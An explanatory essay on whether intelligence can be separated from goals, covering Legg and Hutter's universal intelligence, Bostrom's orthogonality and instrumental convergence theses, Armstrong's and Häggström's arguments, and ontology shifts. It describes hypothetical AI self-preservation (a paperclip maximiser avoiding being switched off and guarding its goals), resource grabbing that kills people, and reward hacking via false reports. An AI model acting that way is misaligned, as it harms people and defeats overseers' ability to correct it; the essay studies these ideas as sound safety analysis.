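# Can intelligence be separated from goals, and does a brain need knowledge that does not help it survive?

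## What "smarter" and "successful" can mean

Philosophers, decision theorists and evolutionary biologists who study how intelligence relates to goals most often define intelligence as an agent's skill at achieving goals. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a fruit fly or a chess program. These researchers ask whether an agent's level of intelligence gives any clue to what it ultimately wants. They also ask whether an agent can be smarter than its rivals in a way that never shows in its long-run success. Natural selection can act only on success, so the answer affects whether a brain would ever evolve to spend resources on knowledge that brings no benefit.

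The answers to both questions depend on how we define intelligence and success. If intelligence simply means success, an agent that understands more than its neighbour but gains nothing by it is no smarter, so the definition settles the question about useless knowledge without any evidence about brains. It also settles part of the question about goals. If success means leaving many descendants, only agents that behave as though they wanted descendants can count as intelligent, but if it means getting whatever one happens to want, the definition doesn't restrict which goals an intelligent agent can have.

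An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because achieving it helps with something else. If someone saves money to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and travel is a final goal unless it serves some further end. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He proposes that more or less any level of intelligence, in this sense, could go with more or less any final goal, and he calls this the orthogonality thesis.

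### Four measures

The most direct way to rank agents is by how far each achieves its own final goals. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected dozens of definitions of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. One, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, comes close to this idea, as it defines intelligence as skill in getting whatever one wants in life within one's own social setting, whether good grades or a career in basketball. But getting what one wants takes more than thinking. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the blogger Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that such a definition turns intelligence into power, which in human societies comes mostly from the authority and trust that get other people to cooperate.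 He contrasts rulers with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. This is a strong objection to ranking people by their results but a weaker one to ranking them by skill, since a fair test of skill would give Stalin and Trevithick the same position and resources and see who got further towards his own goals.

Success can also mean surviving and reproducing. Fitness is the long-run rate at which a type of organism or agent leaves copies of itself. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Hardly anyone would accept that ranking, which is a reason to distinguish fitness from intelligence. Fitness also differs from achieving final goals. Bostrom points out that an evolved creature, even an alien one, would probably care about food, temperature, injury,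 predators and offspring. Those concerns presumably helped its ancestors breed, but the creature need not want copies of itself. A composer, for example, may achieve all her final goals without having children.

One can also call an agent smart because it knows a lot or reasons well, regardless of the results. Much of an agent's knowledge is in its world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the effects of actions. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon suggested in 1921 that intelligence is the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter respond by asking whether a library would then be intelligent, and add that information nobody can use is better called data than knowledge.

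That answer dismisses useless knowledge quickly, but two of Legg and Hutter's own examples make the question look harder. In the first, an environment has a complicated structure but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. An agent with a perfect world model scores the same there as one that does nothing, although most people would say that the first understands more. In the second, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth round a sensible player has settled on yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. So even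 when intelligence is defined by success, the two are linked on average, and a good reasoner can still do worse than a lucky one in a single case.

People can easily switch between these senses in the middle of an argument. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for thinking AI threatens human survival makes this mistake. As they reconstruct it, the case has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise needs *general* intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They think the second holds only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in pursuing goals already given. If so, the two premises do not combine into a valid argument. A reply,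 *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), rejects this criticism and defends the usual case, but even if that case is valid, the word "intelligence" is still ambiguous.

### Performance across many environments

The remaining measure, performance across many possible environments, has the most exact definition of the four. Legg and Hutter boiled their collection down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

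$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
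- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description.
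- $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted scores, and the total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Some weighting is unavoidable, because the infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although a longer polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

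Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ in every case, but rough comparisons are possible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is superb at one fairly complex game and useless at everything else, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. The learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

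In this scheme, the rewards come from the environment, which therefore determines what counts as doing well. An agent that ignored the rewards and pursued some other final goal would score poorly, however good its plans were. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system between agent and environment. As it stands, $\Upsilon$ measures how well an agent achieves goals set from outside, which can differ from how well it achieves its own.

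Critics have mostly objected to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

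The most damaging result came from one of the measure's inventors. Program lengths depend on the choice of reference computer. This matters little for $K$ alone, because changing the computer shifts all the lengths by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice can drastically change the ranking of agents. They take any computable policy, sensible or not, and add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from it. If the reference computer gives this environment enough weight, the policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. With another reference computer, AIXI, the idealised agent that tops the original ranking, scores close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

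Their reference computers are contrived. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the choice of computer, though they expected little change among simple ones. They may be right, but nobody has found a principled way to choose the computer, so any claim that one agent is more broadly capable than another depends on an assumption about which environments count and how much.

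### A generalist and a specialist

A small example shows how much turns on that assumption. The figures are made up.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.37 |

The generalist has a much higher average. But if only environment 1 occurs, the specialist scores 0.9 to the generalist's 0.7, and the generalist's competence in the other two environments doesn't add to its score. More generally, if environment 1 occurs a share *p* of the time, the specialist averages 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which is more than 0.7 when *p* exceeds three quarters.

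Weighting by simplicity can also favour either agent, depending on which environments have the shorter programs. If a 2-bit program describes environment 1 and 5-bit programs describe the other two, the weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/32, and the specialist scores slightly higher, 0.231 to 0.219. If environment 1 has the 5-bit program and the others have 2-bit programs, the same two agents score about 0.37 for the generalist and 0.08 for the specialist. Deep Blue is roughly in the specialist's position in this second case.

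*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more practical version, with AIXI as the generalist and Google's self-driving car system as the specialist. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no particular knowledge of the Earth, but Google's system would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving. A proof in AIXI's favour showed that no agent can beat it in one environment without losing to it in another. Leike and Hutter later showed that the same is true of every policy over the class of all computable environments, so the result does not set AIXI apart.

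Under natural selection, the weight of each environment depends on what a lineage actually encounters. An environment that never occurs has no weight, even if its description is short, so a broader range of abilities makes no difference to fitness if the extra abilities help only there.

### Capacity, cost and what selection leaves

A rarely used ability can still be valuable. A driver who can steer out of a skid may need to do so only once in ten years, but that one time may justify the practice. Legg and Hutter say that if an agent had no goal, or no wish to act on the world, its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That describes an ability that is never used, whereas many real abilities go unused for long periods and are then needed. Ordinary tests can miss such abilities. Most intelligence tests measure what a person knows and can already solve, so someone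 who learns very fast but has had little schooling may do badly.

The distinction matters for goals too. Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent agent should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since people sometimes do both. The human example shows that this ability exists, but not how often another kind of agent would use it, or whether that agent would change its final goals when it did.

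Abilities also use resources. Bounded rationality means choosing well when thinking, memory and information all take time, energy or other resources. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resource use out of their definition of intelligence. They say that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller, and that an absurdly large look-up table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. This is defensible as a view about what the word means, but it does not carry over to fitness. The rat would have a human's abilities while needing only a rat's food, and two animals with the same $\Upsilon$ can leave very different numbers of descendants if one needs more food to achieve it. Gathering information also uses resources, which the animal has to recover somehow.

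The agents that could exist differ from the agents that selection tends to produce. Bostrom states that his thesis is about which agents could exist. Almost any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, though not necessarily easy to build. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a formal model of selection called the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It starts with agents drawn at random, with simple ones most likely, and places several of them together in an environment. After each round, an agent's chance of dying depends on the rewards it has collected, and replacements are drawn from the previous generation's mix. After many rounds, some kinds of agent are common and others extremely rare.

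Here the other agents are part of the environment, so which skills are useful depends on which other agents are present. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took up this idea because, in an earlier test with few other agents, humans had scored only about the same as fairly simple learning programs. They suspect that the test gave too little opportunity to use social intelligence. The full process is far too large to run, and they treat it as a theoretical construct. But it shows that a kind of mind can be possible and still never appear, because at every stage its place was taken by something that needed fewer resources or was better suited to the other agents.

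## The paperclip maximiser: can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it might just run a factory well. If it became far more intelligent than people, it could work out how to get more metal, energy and factories, and eventually how to turn the whole Earth, including everyone on it, into paperclips. It would have reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use and they might try to switch it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a paper that Bostrom published in 2003 and calls it a stock example of an AI agent with arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goals.

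Bostrom uses the paperclip maximiser to argue against the assumption that a very intelligent being would want what wise people want, such as knowledge, the good of others or refined culture. He thinks we misjudge other minds because we know only one kind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and all human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. An artificial mind need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation, and might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

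### Bostrom's thesis and Hume

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, but it has several caveats. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Even someone who knew how to make a superintelligent machine might not know how to give it a chosen goal.

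The thesis draws a good deal on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything about metals, factories and human suffering without acquiring any new final goal.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a version of this point in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He starts from the questions a paperclip maximiser would have to answer. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?" are both questions of fact, and the machine can answer them without any view about what is good or what anyone ought to do. If it takes a person apart for the atoms, it never considers the value of human life, so it is not disagreeing with us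 about it.

### Instrumental goals that most agents share

Even if an intelligent agent could want almost anything, some of its behaviour may be predictable. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, because some things help with almost any project. He lists staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal may not limit the resources an agent acquires. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. If it had nothing better to do, it would never stop checking, because each check would make success slightly more certain.

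A human example shows why an agent would keep its final goals. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them after taking it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it love humanity, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

Better thinking is useful only when the benefit justifies the resources it uses. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. His biological example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A paperclip maximiser has no interest in electromagnetism for its own sake, but according to Arbital it need not lose to a more curious rival. If we can see that physics would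 eventually lead to more paperclips, a machine at least as intelligent can see it too. This argument is weaker for research whose uses nobody could foresee, although a machine could also learn that such research is worthwhile on average.

Philosophers have recently questioned the convergence thesis, especially the claim that most agents would seek power. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some shared instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them, and that Thorstad thinks the best-known mathematical theorems do not show what their users think they show. Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and the draw favours no outcome in advance.

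Suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to outcome A and a door behind which it can pick either B or C. A random goal is equally likely to rank any of the three highest, so the agent takes the second door two times out of three. We can therefore predict, without knowing what it wants, that it will probably keep its options open. But if one door offers A or B and the other offers C or D, we can't predict its choice by counting options. Tarsney proves that no shared instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Predictions improve when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, and he concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth".

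### Weak and strong orthogonality

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that for almost any goal, there could be an arbitrarily intelligent agent pursuing it. The strong form is that building or running such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

He explains the difference by imagining that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to grow food and do useful research along the way. The weak form holds that, since the problem is solvable, some possible agent would solve it without being paid, simply because it wanted paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent would need no odd defect in its thinking. The strong form would be false if an unpaid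 paperclip maker needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and if that blind spot made it a worse planner than the paid one.

Some goals are impossible for anyone to achieve, however much they are paid. For example, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so an agent's failure to do it does not count against either form of the thesis.

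A third claim, empirical orthogonality, is that training, selection and competition could in practice leave highly intelligent agents with arbitrary goals. It could be false even if the other two were true, because an agent might be possible and need no more resources to run than any other, yet no process that people or nature use would produce it.

The simplest argument for the weak form is that there are so many possible minds. If a design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> designs, and any one of them could make the claim "no intelligent mind wants paperclips" false. But the same reasoning seems to show that a brilliant mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky concedes that the number of minds alone cannot settle the matter, and looks for a difference between goals and beliefs. A mind with false arithmetic would get its engineering wrong, while one with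 an unusual preference could make the same predictions as everyone else and use them to choose differently.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, thinks that people are far too confident of the strong form. The only robust argument he sees concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't show that agents with different goals would be equally efficient. For instance, a complicated goal might have to shape an agent's behaviour at every scale, and so always take slightly more resources to pursue. If orthogonality does fail, he thinks it is more likely to fail for human values than for making paperclips.

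Christiano also estimates how much a small inefficiency would matter. He imagines two projects in a race that the more productive one wins, with productivity varying at random, typically by a factor of two. A 5% handicap reduces a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. So the strong form could be slightly false with little effect on a single race, although a handicap that lasted through a long competition would matter more.

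### The admitted exceptions

Armstrong defends the thesis in detail in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he first concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient may start at any level of intelligence, but it won't stay there, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. Other goals refer to intelligence less directly, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. Armstrong excludes all of these, as well as goals too complicated to use, since an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act on it.

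He does allow impossible goals. For example, an agent can set out to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It will soon realise that it has to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

These exceptions make little difference to the worry about AI. The goal of making paperclips does not mention the agent's intelligence and takes one line to state. Human values would take much longer to describe, but people hold them, so they can't be too complicated for an intelligent agent to hold.

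The exceptions cause more trouble for the thesis as a general law. A commenter on the Arbital article points out that defenders of the thesis also exclude circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a little for each exchange and end up with what he started with but less money. If defenders may exclude any goal that turns out to conflict with intelligence, the thesis is true by definition and does not show which goals remain. The reply in the same discussion is that no argument resting on orthogonality needs circular preferences, because a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent machine are both still possible without them. That is enough for those two cases, but someone might still prove that high intelligence rules out other goals that nobody has thought to exclude.

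### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost any of the final goals that remain after these exclusions. He ignores lower levels of intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider. He begins with agents that nobody could build and works towards ones that people might build.

The first is AIXI, the idealised agent that tops Legg and Hutter's ranking. AIXI considers every account of its surroundings that a computer could in principle simulate and gives simpler accounts more weight. It revises the weights as observations arrive and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could fully carry out this procedure. AIXI matters to Armstrong's argument because its reward is separate from its predictions. Suppose an agent predicts that one plan would yield 100 paperclips and no trees, and that another would yield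 100 trees and no paperclips. If we reward it for trees instead of paperclips, it changes its choice but not its predictions. So for any goal with measurable progress, there is a version of AIXI rewarded for achieving it.

This supports weak orthogonality in theory, but not quite for the goal of making paperclips. AIXI maximises its reward signal, so a false report of a new paperclip would work as well as a real one. Yudkowsky makes a related point about AIXI-tl, a version with limited computing time, which can only have goals about its own sensory data. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring goals, but his second imaginary agent largely avoids them. In that example, a vast computer outside the universe predicts the future from the laws of physics and advises an obedient agent inside. Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's rank depends on the reference computer does little to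 weaken Armstrong's argument, which requires a very capable agent with a replaceable goal, but not necessarily the best agent.

Next he asks whether such agents could exist in our world. Imagine that a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources, has some goal G. It designs a machine that obeys the laws of physics and pursues G as effectively as possible. The result would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the question is only whether the design could exist.

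Armstrong then argues that if the thesis were false, there would be some goal G that no efficient real-world agent could have. Even a designer with unlimited intelligence and time could not create such an agent, and neither could a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources. Reward-based training and evolutionary pressure could not produce one either. A rich and determined society could not even achieve G itself, since it would then be an intelligent agent pursuing G. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to believe, given what we know of human nature.

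All these consequences follow from the first claim, as Armstrong says, so together they are no more evidence than that claim alone, but they show how much its defender has to accept. They also depend on what counts as having a goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever happens, ice cream is among its goals. A society making paperclips under threat would pass this test, although its members might want only to survive. A critic could therefore accept everything Armstrong says about societies and still deny that any intelligent being could want paperclips for their own sake. With his test, the argument supports the weak form for physically possible agents, but not the strong form, because the agent could be as cumbersome as a whole society.

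The third step concerns AIs of about human ability that people could build. If an AI's program contains an explicit utility function, the designer can replace it without changing the planning machinery. This is the best support Armstrong gives for the strong form, since every goal uses the same machinery. But he notes that neural networks, evolved programs and people have no separate utility function to replace.

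For those cases he starts with the range of human motives, which have included those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and crowds who enjoyed public executions. If any human ever had a certain goal, he argues, an AI could have it too, if only as a digital copy of that person's brain. To cover other goals, he considers a person with a gun to her head, who will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands and is no less intelligent than before. A designer could build both roles into one program, with a capable part that values its own survival and a simple part that threatens to erase it unless it makes progress towards G. Seen from outside, the whole program would pursue G. This again supports only the weak form, and if anything it is a problem for the strong form, because the program needs an extra part to enforce the goal. Armstrong expects a humanlike subordinate to adopt the imposed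 goal eventually, as some hostages come to side with their captors, and the enforcer would then be unnecessary.

The last step deals with machines more intelligent than any human. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for them. People might be unable to give such a machine certain large classes of goals, or every such machine might end up with one of a few goals. He thinks the second idea sounds plausible only when it is described as rational beings arriving at the same morality, but absurd when it is described as very efficient algorithms all performing the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The designers would also have goals of their own and would try to stop the machine's goals from drifting. For the second idea to hold, they would have to fail nearly every time, even if they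 knew about the danger and took precautions. Armstrong admits that this argument is less effective against the idea that people can't give a machine some kinds of goals.

His most persuasive case is the Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose a human-level AI with goal G asks an Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then chooses the one that best serves G. Together they act like a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore seems to have to deny that Oracles are possible, yet every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. But a human-level AI can ask only about plans it thinks of. The pair might do much worse than a single machine that both invented and tested plans, so the Oracle is evidence for weak orthogonality but not for the strong form.

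### Does the argument for AI risk use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk relies on two senses of intelligence, general and instrumental. They illustrate this with an imagined, greatly improved Go program. People who fear such machines suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" or "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. To become dangerous, the program must consider more than the game itself, as an adult does when she lets a small child win at chess because she realises that the point is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could do this would be unable to question its own goal.

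In his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that the program could consider all these thoughts but denies that it would accept them all. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods. If the program defines utility as Go victories, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false when the number of victories stays the same.

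To replace its goal, the program would also need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

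Bostrom allows for unusual cases in which an agent would change its final goals. A more powerful AI might be able to read the paperclip maximiser's program and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It might also promise to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine obeys. The machine would obey, because there would then be more paperclips. Bostrom also mentions gentler cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade.

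Häggström's reply shows that the argument for AI risk can use a single sense of intelligence. Instrumental reasoning is enough for the program to notice the off switch, because noticing it helps the program win. But his answer to Lindenfors is true by definition. It describes what a genuine paperclip maximiser would do, and leaves open whether a machine that people built or trained would be one. Häggström doubts that humans have final goals, and suspects that we change direction partly because we don't know what we want. A machine whose goals were just as unclear might well revise them, as Müller and Cannon expect. Its goals might also shift because its concepts changed as it learned, even if it never chose to revise its goals.

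### Would a good enough reasoner find and follow moral truths?

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some conclude that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that people matter more than paperclips, and would act accordingly. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book on superintelligence, quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who calls the general form of this argument the motivating belief objection. The argument holds that some true beliefs move anyone who has them to act, and that more intelligent agents have more true beliefs. A sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore acquire these motivating beliefs, which would rule out some goals and make others unavoidable. A realist can add that people discover mathematical truths without observing them, and that a mind able to do this has no obvious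 reason to miss moral truths.

Besides realism, this conclusion requires that intelligence lead agents to the moral facts and that knowing those facts be enough to make agents act on them. Hume would deny the last requirement, and Bostrom argues that orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be a powerful machine so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

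Danaher thinks a committed realist would reject the first suggestion because, on the realist's view, moral beliefs probably outweigh everything else. He also finds it hard to imagine a machine without anything like beliefs. He thinks the remaining suggestion is harder to defeat. If intelligence is skill at getting what one wants, an agent needs true beliefs only where they help it do so. He compares this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution favours whatever helps genes survive, which need not include a mind that finds the truth.

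A different worry is that an agent with a strange enough goal would be irrational, however well it planned. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but says the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence".

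This may seem to settle the question by definition, but so would a realist's definition of "intelligent" that included having reasonable goals. Arbital's answer is that the word makes no practical difference, because a machine that can build shells of solar collectors around stars is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent. To refute the thesis, then, a realist would have to show that a machine that ignored moral truth would also be worse at predicting or planning.

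Häggström's discussion of the Go program illustrates why this is hard to show. He replaces the vague word "utility" with something definite, such as the number of times an act breaks the Ten Commandments. A program could surely count those correctly and still care only about Go, just as a historian can know the laws of a religion she doesn't follow. The realist will answer that counting broken commandments isn't the same as knowing what is right. But if knowing what is right includes caring about it, the uncaring program lacks moral knowledge by definition, and we still have no reason to think it plans any worse.

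Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality*, which Armstrong discusses, argues that every agent must follow a principle of consistency that requires it to respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If Gewirth was right, a paperclip maximiser that killed people would be making a mistake in reasoning. Armstrong does not answer this argument directly. Earlier in his paper, when explaining why he approaches such questions through computation, he remarks that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. The comparison makes Gewirth's conclusion look unlikely but does not show an error in his reasoning. Danaher is sympathetic to some versions of the motivating belief objection, but he recommends proceeding for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophy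 is unsettled and the possible harm is great.

### Does "possible" become "uncorrelated"?

In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, so that knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. Bostrom describes intelligence and goals as two axes along which agents can "freely vary", which can suggest that they are uncorrelated too. Some people then argue that a superintelligent machine could have any goal, that very few goals are compatible with human survival, and that the machine will therefore almost certainly have a fatal one. Critics object that this treats a claim about what could exist as a claim about what is likely. An engineer could build a bridge of almost any width, but road bridges come in a limited range of widths because people want lorries to cross them. Similarly, every pairing of goal and intelligence might be possible, while most real machines might still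 have goals close to those their makers intended.

The main defenders can reply that they never claimed otherwise. Armstrong says he won't try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamical sense. He expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams whose methods aim at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Tarsney reconstructs the argument for AI risk as requiring both orthogonality and a separate premise that aligning an AI with chosen values is difficult, or at least that nobody can be confident of success before using the AI. He thinks it is still unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies will be hard.

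So the complaint is a fair criticism of many uses of the thesis but doesn't refute it. The defenders' wording has encouraged the confusion, however. Armstrong also writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which a reader could easily take as a statement about likelihood. And Bostrom says that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is a claim about how easy such machines are to build, and it needs separate evidence.

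Such evidence is thin. Armstrong opens with a list of scientists: Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became a murderer. These cases show that a brilliant person can be cruel, but not that intelligence and ethics are uncorrelated even among humans, because Armstrong picked striking individuals rather than taking a sample. If Bostrom is right that human minds are very alike, we would learn little about machines even from a proper sample of people.

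*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, whose abilities evolved alongside the needs they served. But the argument does not show that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible, since a designer might still combine abilities and goals that never evolved together. It does give a reason to doubt empirical orthogonality wherever the process that makes an agent more capable also shapes its goals.

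## An agent whose concepts change: do its goals stay the same?

Suppose an engineer around 1900 builds a machine to make as much diamond as possible. He knows that diamond is carbon in which every atom bonds to four others, but nobody has yet discovered the atomic nucleus. The machine's world model treats atoms as basic and labels each with a number for its type, 6 for carbon. Its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The machine then does some physics and finds that the world is made of nuclei, electrons and quantum fields rather than basic atoms. Nothing in its new model carries the label 6, so it isn't clear what the machine should now count.

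This example is slightly adapted from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. Häggström argued that a machine would never swap its goal for a better one, because it could judge the replacement only by its existing goal. His argument assumes that the machine can still apply that goal. But the diamond maker's best theory no longer contains the things it was told to count, even though the machine has not chosen to give up diamonds.

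The common-sense answer is that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, so the machine should keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula that would make a machine take it. To show what could go wrong, the article describes a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Because this machine cannot accept nuclear physics, it explains its experiments by the simplest classical universe that fits them, in which a giant computer made of ordinary atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to make diamonds in the imagined world outside that computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in the real world.

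Even a machine that took the common-sense step would have to settle some details. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal from before the discovery of neutrons doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. That definition includes carbon-14, but only someone who knew about neutrons could have written it. People face a similar problem with chimpanzees if they start to think of a person as a collection of mental abilities, because they then have to decide how much to care about an animal that has only some of those abilities.

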